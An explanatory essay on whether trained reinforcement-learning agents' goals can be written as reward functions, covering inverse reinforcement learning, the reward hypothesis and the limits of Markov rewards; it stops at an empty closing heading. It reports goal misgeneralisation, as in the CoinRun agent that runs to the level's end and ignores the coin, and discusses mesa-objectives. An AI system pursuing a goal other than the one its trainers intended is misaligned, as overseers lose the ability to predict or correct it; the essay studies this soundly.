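# Can the goals of trained AI agents be written as reward functions?

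## Reward functions, policies and what an observer can infer

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward. The designer of the task specifies the reward with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every step the agent might take. Reward functions can also be used to describe goals. An observer can look for a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour and treat it as a description of the agent's goal. AI safety researchers care about this second use because a trained agent may not pursue what its trainers rewarded, and they want a way to find out what it pursues instead.

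Both uses assume that the goal has the form of a reward function. A very small example is the easiest way to see how much depends on that assumption.

### A robot on three squares

A robot starts on the left square of a strip of three squares: left, middle and right. At each step it tries to move left or right, but a wall stops it from moving left from the left square. Stepping from the middle to the right square earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. Once on the right square, the robot stays there and earns nothing more.

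This is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning. An MDP has a set of states (here the three squares), a set of actions, a transition function τ that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and landing in s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step from now is worth nine tenths of the same reward now. The return of a trajectory, meaning one whole run of states and actions, is the discounted sum of its rewards:

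G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a stationary policy depends only on the current state. The value of a policy is its expected return. "Always move right" earns nothing on the first step and 1 on the second, so its value is 0.9. A robot that always moves left bumps into the wall forever, so the value of that policy is 0. A robot that tosses a fair coin at every step eventually reaches the right square, but takes longer on average, so its value is about 0.65. The policy ordering ranks every policy by its value. Of these three, "always move right" is highest, followed by coin-tossing and then "always move left".

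A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on anything that happened earlier. Whether a goal is Markov therefore depends on what the state records. Suppose the robot now starts in the middle and has to fetch a parcel from the left square and bring it to the right one. The step from middle to right should earn a reward only if the robot has already been to the left. If the state records only the robot's position, a Markov reward for that step must be the same in both cases. If the state also records whether the robot is carrying the parcel, there are six states instead of three, the step with the parcel can have a different reward from the step without it, and the goal is Markov again. Researchers call this state augmentation, and a reward machine, a small automaton that keeps track of progress, is a systematic way of doing it. State augmentation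 is easy for the person who designs the environment, but much harder for an observer who has only a log of positions and doesn't know about the parcel.

### Running the calculation backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in 2000, and researchers have since used IRL to study animals and to teach machines from expert demonstrations. Skalse and Abate (2024) describe the usual setup in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An observer sees a policy computed from an unknown reward function R and tries to recover R or something close enough to it. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour. The simplest assumption is that the agent acts optimally.

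Suppose the robot moves right twice. A reward of 1 for reaching the right-hand square would explain this, but so would a reward of 5, a penalty for every step spent anywhere else, or a small reward for each move to the right. All of these predict exactly the same behaviour, so watching the robot for longer wouldn't show which is correct.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this ambiguity precise. It treats a kind of evidence as a function f that maps each reward function to what an observer with unlimited data would see if the agent had that reward. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent for that evidence exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). An ideal learner could infer any reward in the true reward's equivalence class, so the evidence identifies the goal better when this class is smaller.

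Describing a class means listing the changes one can make to a reward without changing the evidence. Most of these changes are of three kinds.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive constant, R₂ = c·R₁.

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state. It then adds to every step the discounted potential of the state where the step ends, minus the potential of the state where it begins:

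R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the middle square has a potential of 0.5 and the other two have a potential of 0, the robot gets 0.45 for reaching the middle, 0.5 instead of 1 for going on to the right, and −0.5 for turning back. "Always right" earns 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, and a round trip from left to middle and back earns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, both the same as before. Along any trajectory, each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the starting state's potential. Every policy's value therefore shifts by the same constant, and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

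Redistribution over next states needs some chance in the environment. Make the floor slippery, so that a move from middle to right succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the robot in the middle. A reward of 1 for arriving has an expected value of 0.8. So does a reward of 0.8 for trying, whatever comes of it. In general, redistribution is any change that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state, where S′ is the random next state:

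E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)]

Letting rewards depend on the next state also leaves the observer free to assign any reward to transitions that cannot happen. Making rewards depend only on the state and the action removes this ambiguity, but the reward function then cannot distinguish the goal of reaching an outcome from the goal of trying to reach it.

### How much each kind of evidence settles

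The optimal policy is the weakest evidence of the ones considered here. Skalse and colleagues show that a policy which takes every optimal action with some probability fixes the reward only up to what they call optimality-preserving transformations. R₂ belongs to the class if there is some function ψ on states such that

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under R₁. In words: invent any values you like for the states, make the optimal actions live up to those values exactly, and let every other action fall short. The shortfall can be a hair or a mile.

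Suppose the robot on the dry floor also earns 0.08 each time it bumps into the left wall. "Always right" is still the only optimal policy, because setting off at once gives 0.9 and bumping once before setting off gives 0.89. But "always left" is now worth 0.8 and coin-tossing about 0.76, so the order of these two inferior policies has reversed. An observer who sees only the optimal robot cannot detect this. Skalse and Abate prove that every environment, except the degenerate one with a single state and two actions, has two reward functions with the same optimal policies but different policy orderings.

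Noise in an agent's choices helps an observer infer its reward function. Most IRL methods assume that the agent is only roughly optimal, and one common model is Boltzmann rationality. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses a with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where a larger β means less noise. The similar maximal causal entropy policy maximises expected return plus a bonus for unpredictable choices at every step. Both kinds of agent make a mistake less often when it loses them more return. With β = 10, a Boltzmann-rational robot on the left square moves right about 71 per cent of the time under the original reward. If bumping the wall also gives a reward of 0.08, the figure is 52 per cent. An observer can therefore use the frequency of the errors to infer how much the agent stands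 to lose by them, but an agent that never errs gives no such information.

For both noisy models, Skalse and colleagues find that the class consists only of potential shaping and redistribution. It excludes scaling because doubling the reward doubles the gaps in value between actions, which makes the robot visibly more decisive. Scaling is excluded only if the observer knows the noise parameter β, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling the reward.

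The third case is the policy ordering. Nobody observes a complete ranking of policies directly, but there is a good argument for caring about it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that training rarely finds the optimal policy in complex environments, so a reward that gets only the optimum right may steer the agent badly among the policies training does find. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that, if every state is reachable, two rewards induce the same ordering if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. The examples show that these changes preserve the ordering. Roughly, no others do because a policy's value is a linear function of how often the policy makes each step. Two linear functions that rank all policies alike must be positive multiples of each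 other plus a constant, and shaping and redistribution account for every change that adds only a constant.

| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect | Does it settle the policy ordering? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any that keep the same optimal actions in every state | No, outside the one-state, two-action case |
| Noisily optimal policy, known noise level | Potential shaping, redistribution | Yes |
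| Policy ordering | Potential shaping, redistribution, positive scaling | Yes, by definition |

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that an observer with unlimited data on a noisy agent, and a correct model of the noise, will infer a reward function that ranks every policy as the true one does. This is about the most favourable result there is for inferring rewards from behaviour.

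The guarantee holds only in the environment where the observer watched the agent. On the slippery floor, a reward of 20.8 for arriving on the right square and −79.2 for slipping averages 0.8 per attempt at 80 per cent grip, so no behaviour on that floor can distinguish it from the two sensible rewards above. At 79 per cent grip the average is −0.2, and a robot that maximises this reward stops trying to cross. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, redistribution can give an action any expected reward. Changing the discount factor can also break the guarantee, through potential shaping. On the dry floor, raising the potential of the middle square from 0.5 to 5 does not change the best policy at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.5 the best policy is to pace between the left and middle squares forever.

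An observer could rule out a reward like 20.8 and −79.2 by bringing in a prior about which rewards are plausible for a real agent. That is reasonable, but the prior, not the behaviour, then rules it out. Skalse and Abate examine several ways of building in such assumptions and find their analysis largely unchanged. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most existing methods, including the most popular ones, pick an arbitrary reward from the set that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing whatever does best under the worst-case reward in the set.

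### From demonstrators to trained agents

In most of this work, the observed agent is a person or an expert whose goal the machine should learn. The same question applies to a trained agent, and is more pointed there because the trainers already know one candidate reward, the one they used, and want to know whether the agent has adopted it.

The terms "behavioural objective" and "mesa-objective" come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper gives the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. A reward for reaching doors and a reward for reaching red things agree throughout training, so in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent might head for either. The behavioural objective is the goal that an agent's behaviour appears to serve. The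 paper defines it more formally as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, an idea it credits to Leike and colleagues. The mesa-objective is the criterion that a trained system uses internally, if it works by searching over possible actions or plans.

The definition is convenient but has two problems. First, even perfect IRL recovers only an equivalence class of reward functions, so a system has a set of behavioural objectives rather than one, and the size of that set depends on the evidence. Second, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, arguably everything has a behavioural objective, including a bottle cap. One can always write a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for anything else. For an agent that always takes the same action in the same state, this trivial objective fits the behaviour as well as any informative one. Hubinger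 and colleagues expect systems that really optimise to have more meaningful behavioural objectives, but acknowledge that this needs more work. Some researchers go further and deny that trained agents have reward functions at all.

The best-known demonstration that trained agents can pick up the wrong goal uses CoinRun, a video game that first appeared in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from an ordinary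 failure, such as dying or getting stuck, because the agent gets through the level competently but goes to the wrong place.

Success rates alone can hide this. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent a baseline agent managed. The trained agent was picking up coins that lay on its way, and it carried on to the right when it missed one. More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that the problem became rarer as they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make the agent pursue them anywhere.

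Nobody could have told from watching the agent in training whether "get the coin" or "get to the end" better described its goal. The two rewards differ only on steps in levels where the coin is elsewhere, and those levels never came up in training. Skalse and colleagues prove that an agent's trajectories do not constrain the reward on unreachable steps, so the two rewards were in the same equivalence class during training. The test levels do include such steps, and there "get to the end" fits the agent's behavior better.

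But written out, that second goal in *CoinRun* is a reward of 1 when the agent *first* gets to the right of the level. For the coin, "first" makes no difference, because collecting the coin ends the level. Under the original rules, reaching the right-hand end without the coin doesn't end the level, so the agent could leave and come back. Whether the second arrival earns a reward depends on whether there was an earlier one, which the agent's position on the screen doesn't record. Taken literally, then, probably the most familiar example of a learned goal in the field has the parcel problem.

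Adding one bit to the state would fix this particular case, provided the observer knows to add it. The classes don't indicate that a bit is missing. Each is a set of Markov rewards over the states the observer chose at the outset, and more evidence can only remove rewards from that set. What can an observer learn from these classes if the agent's goal is not a Markov reward?

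## The view that any coherent goal can be written as a reward

Much of reinforcement learning proceeds as if every genuine goal could be written as a reward function. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, stated this idea in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. He meant it as a hypothesis, but Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that researchers now often presuppose it.

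John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. If Sutton is right, a reward function is at least the right kind of thing to look for when trying to find out a trained agent's goal.

The hypothesis is trivially true, though, if "goal" just means a fixed rule for which action to take in each state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that a reward of +1 for following the rule and −1 for breaking it then always works. This is the same reward function as the bottle cap's, and it is uninformative. A more useful definition of "goal" would also specify how good or bad the alternatives are.

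### Goals as preferences over histories

The strongest defence of the hypothesis, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), starts from such a reading. It looks for the exact conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. It defines a history as a finite sequence of steps, each made up of an observation and an action. A goal is then a preference relation over probability distributions over histories, which determines whether one distribution is at least as good as another. Distributions are needed because both the environment and the agent may behave randomly.

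The environment is not part of the definition and only limits which distributions an agent can bring about. One policy is better than another if the histories it produces are preferable at every length beyond some point, so the definition can cover tasks that never end.

Bowling and colleagues define a coherent goal using the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed in the 1940s. The axioms apply to preferences among uncertain outcomes, such as whether a courier robot's parcel arrives on time, late or dented, or gets lost.

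- **Completeness.** For any A and B, A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A. A late parcel is better than a dented one, worse, or exactly as good, and "they can't be compared" is not an allowed answer.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. If on time beats late and late beats dented, on time beats dented.
- **Independence.** Mixing both sides with the same third distribution, in the same proportion, never changes their order. If late beats dented, then a coin toss between late and lost beats a coin toss between dented and lost.
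- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. There is some gamble, say a 70 per cent chance of on time and a 30 per cent chance of lost, that is as good as late for certain.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each history, such that the better of two distributions always has the higher expected utility. In the last example's gamble, setting u(on time) = 1 and u(lost) = 0 means u(late) must be 0.7. Only the zero and unit are arbitrary, so au + b with a positive a represents the same preferences as u. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares this to language. A reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences it represents.

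Each axiom except transitivity has serious critics. Abel, a co-author of *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, and his colleagues warn in *Three Dogmas* that completeness rules out goals involving values some philosophers consider incomparable, such as happiness and justice. Continuity fails if one outcome is so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study such goals in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* because they may be useful in AI safety. Hausner proved in 1954 that utilities still exist without continuity, but each is a list of numbers, and the second number matters only when the first ones tie.

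The defence's best argument concerns independence. Suppose the courier should deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping its average battery use within a fixed budget. Plan A delivers one parcel and uses exactly the budget. Plan B delivers ten and overspends by one unit. Plan C delivers none and saves one unit. A is better than B, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose the courier tosses a fair coin and follows C on heads. If it follows A on tails, it delivers half a parcel on average. If it follows B on tails, it delivers five, and its average battery use is exactly on budget. The mixture with B is therefore better than the mixture with A, which violates independence.

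Bowling and colleagues argue that the constrained goal also breaks a principle weaker than independence, which they call sequential consistency. It requires that a goal's ranking of two continuations not change when the event before them goes from possible to certain. Before the toss, the right plan is to choose B on tails, but once the coin has landed tails, B is over budget and A is right. They find this much harder to accept than a breach of independence alone, which might only show that independence is too strict, since designers write constraints like this all the time. I think most readers would agree that it is odd for a goal's best plan to become wrong halfway through.

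Still, a goal that breaks an axiom is not necessarily unreasonable. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents several objectives that break the axioms and leaves open whether the objectives or the axioms are at fault.

### A reward from differences in utility

For anyone who accepts the four axioms, the hypothesis is already true in a weak sense. Write h·t for the history h followed by the step t, and pay the agent for each step whatever that step adds to the utility:

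r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Over a whole history, these rewards add up to the utility of that history minus the utility of the empty history, so maximising their expected sum is the same as maximising expected utility, with no further assumption needed.

The reward r(t; h) for a step can depend on the entire history h before it, so computing it may require a complete memory of the past. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent or observer with bounded resources may be unable to compute it at all. The theory of inverse reinforcement learning mostly assumes a Markov reward, and getting from a history-dependent reward to a Markov one requires a fifth axiom.

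### The fifth axiom

Let A and B be two possible futures, and let t·A be the step t followed by A. If rewards are Markov, t can do two things to the value of what follows. It can add a reward of its own, which is the same for both futures, and it can discount them both by the same factor γ(t). The added reward cancels when one compares the two, which leaves

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

An axiom about preferences shouldn't mention utilities, so Bowling and colleagues remove them. Moving the negative terms across gives u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A). Dividing by 1 + γ(t) turns each side into the expected utility of a gamble, and the two gambles must be equally good:

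[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ∼ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

The sign ∼ means "exactly as good as". This condition, called temporal γ-indifference, must hold for every step t and all futures A and B, with γ(t) between 0 and 1. The simplest case is γ(t) = 1, where both gambles are fair coin tosses. If t is a minute's wait, a toss between "wait, then A" and "B now" is as good as a toss between "wait, then B" and "A now". The wait therefore changes the value of either future by the same amount, even if A is far better than B.

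The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each step such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with the empty history worth 0

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem lets us choose u so that the empty history has utility 0. Substituting the empty history for B in the first equation above then gives u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A). Writing the reward r(t) for u(t) gives the result, u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). Conversely, any utility of this form satisfies the fifth axiom because r(t) cancels.

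The discount γ can differ from step to step, so the theorem covers several standard objectives. A constant γ below 1 gives discounted return, a γ of 1 everywhere gives total or average reward, and a γ of 0 ends an episode. The preferences determine which of these applies.

They also determine the reward up to a positive scale factor. Inverse reinforcement learning leaves far more ambiguity, since even a complete ordering of policies cannot reveal potential shaping or redistribution. The theorem narrows the reward further because it starts from a ranking of every finite history, including histories that stop halfway. On the dry floor, giving the middle square a potential of 0.5 changes the value of "step to the middle, then stop" from 0 to 0.45. Ranking that history against doing nothing would reveal the change, but ranking policies that run forever would not.

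Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for building the reward. It needs the break-even gambles for each single step and for each step done twice in a row. The single-step gambles give r(t). Doing t twice is worth r(t) + γ(t)r(t), so the repeated-step gambles then give γ(t) wherever r(t) is not 0. A designer can say which gambles break even for her own goal, but a log of an agent's behaviour doesn't contain this information.

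### A goal that fails the fifth axiom

Now let A and B be two one-step errands, posting a letter and locking the door. The goal is to do both at least once, with utility 1 if both happen and 0 otherwise. This goal satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms because a utility function defines it.

On its own, the history A is worth 0, and so is the history B. Now put errand A in front of each. "A, then A" is still worth 0, but "A, then B" is worth 1. The fifth axiom would require

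u(A·B) − u(A·A) = γ(A)[u(B) − u(A)]

The left side is 1 − 0 = 1, and the right side is γ(A) × 0 = 0. No value of γ(A) can make these equal, so no Markov reward over these steps represents the goal.

The history-based reward can express this goal. It gives 1 for locking the door if the letter has gone and the door was not locked before, and 0 if the letter is still on the table. State augmentation also works if somebody knows what to record. Still, wanting two errands done is not irrational. The first four axioms may be requirements of coherence, but the fifth is a condition on how the goal relates to the steps used to describe the world, and the ordinary goal of buying everything on a shopping list does not meet it.

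Some goals that look just as dependent on history do satisfy the axiom. One is "do A at least once", again with utility 1 for success. Any step other than A leaves the value of the future unchanged, so its reward is 0 and its γ is 1. Doing A makes every future worth exactly 1, so r(A) = 1 and γ(A) = 0. The CoinRun goal of *first* reaching the end of the level has the same form. If the discount can drop to 0 on arrival, this goal needs no extra bit to record whether the agent has already arrived, because nothing after the first arrival counts. But if the agent also cared about something later, such as collecting an item after it arrived, the goal would fail the axiom in the same way as the two errands. An observer who assumes one fixed discount factor, as most methods do, would not find this solution even where it works.

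### Two earlier sets of axioms

The theorem had two predecessors, which define preferences over different things. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, ranks "prospects", each a current state together with the policy the agent follows from there. Pitis avoids ranking finished trajectories because their uncertainty has already been resolved. If a run risked disaster but escaped it, it is unclear whether to judge the run by what happened or by what could have happened.

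Pitis adds three axioms to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. First, policies that would generate identical behaviour are equally good. Second, the ranking of two plans is the same just before and just after the agent takes the action that leads to them (dynamic consistency). Third, as the agent follows a policy for longer and longer before switching to another, the utility approaches that of never switching (horizon continuity). Pitis also assumes that preferences over prospects don't depend on the past, which excludes the two errands from the outset. One can always make this assumption true by treating histories as the same state when they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences from then on. For the errands, this gives four states: neither done, only A, only B, and both. In general, there may be uncountably many states.

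The result is a reward and a discount for each state and action, and the discount may exceed 1 at some steps as long as the future is discounted in the long run. Pitis shows with an example why one fixed discount is not enough. An agent walks forever along one of three parallel paths on a cliff, and it can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path is worth 100, staying on the middle one 0, and staying on the high one 50. With a fixed discount γ of 0.9, the rewards that produce the correct best routes give the high path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. This reversal happens for every fixed γ below 1.

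Pitis also proves that, for any fixed γ, exactly one reward function reproduces the utilities of optimal behaviour. Someone watching an optimal agent on the cliff could therefore always fit an ordinary reward and discount, and nothing they saw would show that this reward ranks the inferior paths wrongly.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rank finite trajectories, as Bowling and colleagues do, and add a single axiom, memorylessness, under which a future that is at least as good as another remains so after any shared past. The errands example violates this axiom, because A and B are equally good on their own but B is better once A is done. Memorylessness implies that each transition has a reward and a positive multiplier on the utility of everything that follows. A stronger axiom, additivity, fixes the multiplier at 1, so that utility is the sum of rewards. Path-obliviousness is stronger still.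 Under it, only the start and end states matter, as in chess but not in gymnastics, and utility is the difference between the potentials of those two states.

| Work | What the preferences rank | Additions to the four axioms | Resulting form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Current state plus later policy | Three axioms and an assumption that the past doesn't matter | Reward and discount per state and action; discount may exceed 1 |
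| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Finite trajectories | Memorylessness | Reward and positive multiplier per transition |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Finite trajectories | Additivity | Plain sum of rewards |
| Bowling and colleagues | Finite histories | Temporal γ-indifference | Reward and discount per step; discount between 0 and 1 |

Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom, temporal γ-indifference, without the upper limit of 1 on γ, and that additivity is the special case γ = 1. The equivalence needs a small correction at γ = 0. After a step that ends everything, all futures are equally good, even if they were not before, which the original memorylessness axiom does not allow. Shakerinava and colleagues amend the axiom to allow such terminal events. They also show that a version of temporal γ-indifference with a constant γ yields the usual discounted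 return.

Based on their results, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that in inverse reinforcement learning, a reward function may describe an agent's preferences poorly unless those preferences satisfy additivity as well as the four axioms.

### The agent's goal and the designer's

The discussion so far applies no matter whose goal it is, but Bowling and colleagues distinguish two cases. A subjective goal belongs to the agent, which can work out its reward from its own observations. An objective goal belongs to a designer, who watches the agent, may see more than it does, and sends it rewards.

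If the designer of the parcel task can see whether the robot is carrying the parcel, her preferences over the histories she observes may satisfy all five axioms. If they do, the theorem applies to her, and she can send the robot the right rewards. She has to apply the discounts before sending the rewards, because the robot receives only one number per step. The number she sends at each step then depends on the discounts that have built up so far, so the signal can depend on history even when the designer's reward does not.

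The theorem guarantees that a designer whose preferences satisfy the axioms can express them as a reward, but not that training on this reward produces an agent with those preferences, or with any preferences that satisfy the axioms.

The gap is wide because the theorem starts from a complete preference relation, while training produces a policy. Completeness requires a ranking of every distribution over histories, including ones the agent never met and could not bring about. Pitis notes that an agent only chooses between futures that begin in its current state, so most of that ranking never shows up in its choices. A policy is compatible with many complete rankings, only some of which satisfy the fifth axiom.

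Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people regularly break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour that results from pursuing it, so people may pursue coherent goals badly. That is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it makes the hypothesis much less useful to an observer. When an agent's choices are inconsistent, its goal may be incoherent, or it may be pursuing a coherent goal badly, and the theorem provides no way to tell which.

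Even maximal causal entropy agents, the noisy agents that are easiest for an observer to interpret, conflict with the axioms. Their objective includes a bonus for unpredictable choices, so they value choosing itself. Suppose such an agent has two actions, each with a return of 1, and the noise parameter β is 10. The state is then worth 1 + (ln 2)/10, or about 1.07. If a coin toss in the environment decided between the same two outcomes, the state would be worth exactly 1. The outcomes and their probabilities are the same in both cases but the values differ, which violates the independence axiom.

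Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by applying independence only to chance events in the environment and using separate axioms for the agent's own choices. Together these axioms single out the Boltzmann policy and its bonus. One of them ties the probability of an action to the value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable. Pitis acknowledges that this assumption is strong and that the result depends heavily on it. The axioms describe how a designer should want an agent to choose, and whether a given trained agent does choose that way is an empirical question.

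## The view that Markov rewards leave out many goals

The axioms determine which preferences a reward can represent, but it is hard to tell from them whether a particular task qualifies. Other researchers start with something a designer might want in a fixed environment and look for a Markov reward that expresses it, but for some ordinary tasks no such reward exists.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. Bob maximises reward, so Alice has to translate her task into a reward function. Researchers often treat a task as a goal state or a best policy, but this leaves out how bad the alternatives are. "Reach the flag as fast as possible" doesn't settle whether walking into a fire is worse than standing still. Alice can therefore state her task in one of three richer forms:

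- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must make every policy in the set optimal from the start state, and every other policy worse.
- A policy order. Alice ranks some or all of the policies, and their values must agree with her ranking.
- A trajectory order. Alice ranks runs of a fixed length, and their returns must agree. An example is "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least reach the subgoal in under twenty".

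The policies here always take the same action in the same state, and the discount factor counts as part of the environment.

The main theorem is that, for each of the three forms, there is a task and an environment in which no Markov reward function realises that task. The theorem does not imply that such tasks are common, or that every environment has one.

### Two doors and two signals

One small example proves the theorem for all three forms. A guard robot walks back and forth between a front door and a back door forever. At each door it can ring a bell (action 1) or flash a lamp (action 2), and neither action affects where it goes next. The task is to use a different signal at each door, and it doesn't matter which door gets which signal.

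There are four policies. Let V₁₂ be the value of ringing at the front and flashing at the back, and name the others in the same way. The acceptable policies are 12 and 21. Because the signals don't affect the route, every policy visits each door equally often. Let d_F and d_B be the discounted numbers of visits to the front and back doors. The value of a policy is then

V_ij = d_F · R(front, i) + d_B · R(back, j)

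Adding the values of the two unacceptable policies gives

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = d_F[R(front, 1) + R(front, 2)] + d_B[R(back, 1) + R(back, 2)] = V₁₂ + V₂₁

Suppose that policies 12 and 21 are both optimal, with value V*. Then V₁₁ + V₂₂ = 2V*. Neither term can exceed V*, so both equal V*. All four policies are therefore optimal, including the two that use the same signal at both doors, so no Markov reward expresses the task.

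A set of acceptable policies is a special case of a policy order, so the example covers that form too. The example also works for two-step trajectories, because their returns, R(front, i) + γR(back, j), obey the same identity. The two errands in the previous section failed similarly, because the worth of the second step depends on the first. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the transitions still does not let a Markov reward express the task.

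Skalse and Abate give a general rule for tasks of this kind. A set of policies is the optimal set of some Markov reward if and only if there is a list of permitted actions for each state such that the set contains exactly the policies that keep to the lists, including those that choose at random among permitted actions. Given such lists, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes exactly these policies optimal. Conversely, all optimal policies share the same optimal values, so an action that is optimal in one state stays optimal whatever the agent does elsewhere. For the guard robot, both doors' lists would have to contain both signals, which would also permit the two unacceptable policies.

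The same rule excludes "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. Every square's list would need all four directions, so a robot that zigzags would be just as good. A Markov reward also cannot make randomness the goal, so "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" is never the only optimal policy.

### How often tasks fail

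Requiring all acceptable policies to be exactly optimal may be too strict. Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker criterion, under which the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each one has a higher value than every unacceptable policy. This helps in some cases. Suppose the guard robot may do anything except flash the lamp at both doors. If the three acceptable policies had equal value, the fourth would have the same value, by the identity above. Under the weaker criterion, a small reward for each ring of the bell is enough. The weaker criterion does not help with the original task, because if V₁₂ and V₂₁ were both greater than V₁₁ and V₂₂, the two sums in the identity could not be equal.

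If a designer fully knows a finite environment, they can test whether any Markov reward expresses a given task. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to earn it. A requirement such as "policy A must beat policy B" is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, searches for rewards that meet all the requirements by the widest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task. Otherwise, the program returns one that does.

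For a set of acceptable policies, the test only has to examine the neighbours, which are the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but a single acceptable policy has only 8 neighbours. Checking the neighbours is enough because any suboptimal policy can be turned into an optimal one through a series of improvements that each change the action in one state. A series that starts outside the acceptable set must pass through a neighbour before entering it, so a policy that beats all the neighbours also beats the policies that come before them.

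The test runs in polynomial time if rewards can take any value. If the rewards must come from a small set such as 0 and 1, finding a reward for a policy order is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely.

Abel and colleagues used the test to estimate how often a Markov reward cannot express a task. For each data point, they drew 200 random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, and counted how many a Markov reward could express. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, random transitions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They varied these settings and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the tasks. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different, and it was higher under the weaker criterion.

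The rule about lists explains much of this. For two deterministic policies to be the only optimal ones, they must differ in exactly one state, and only one in ten random pairs from the 81 do. Most random tasks of this kind must therefore fail under the strict criterion. But two random policies are rarely anything a person would call a goal, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many of people's actual goals would fail.

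### Several objectives at once

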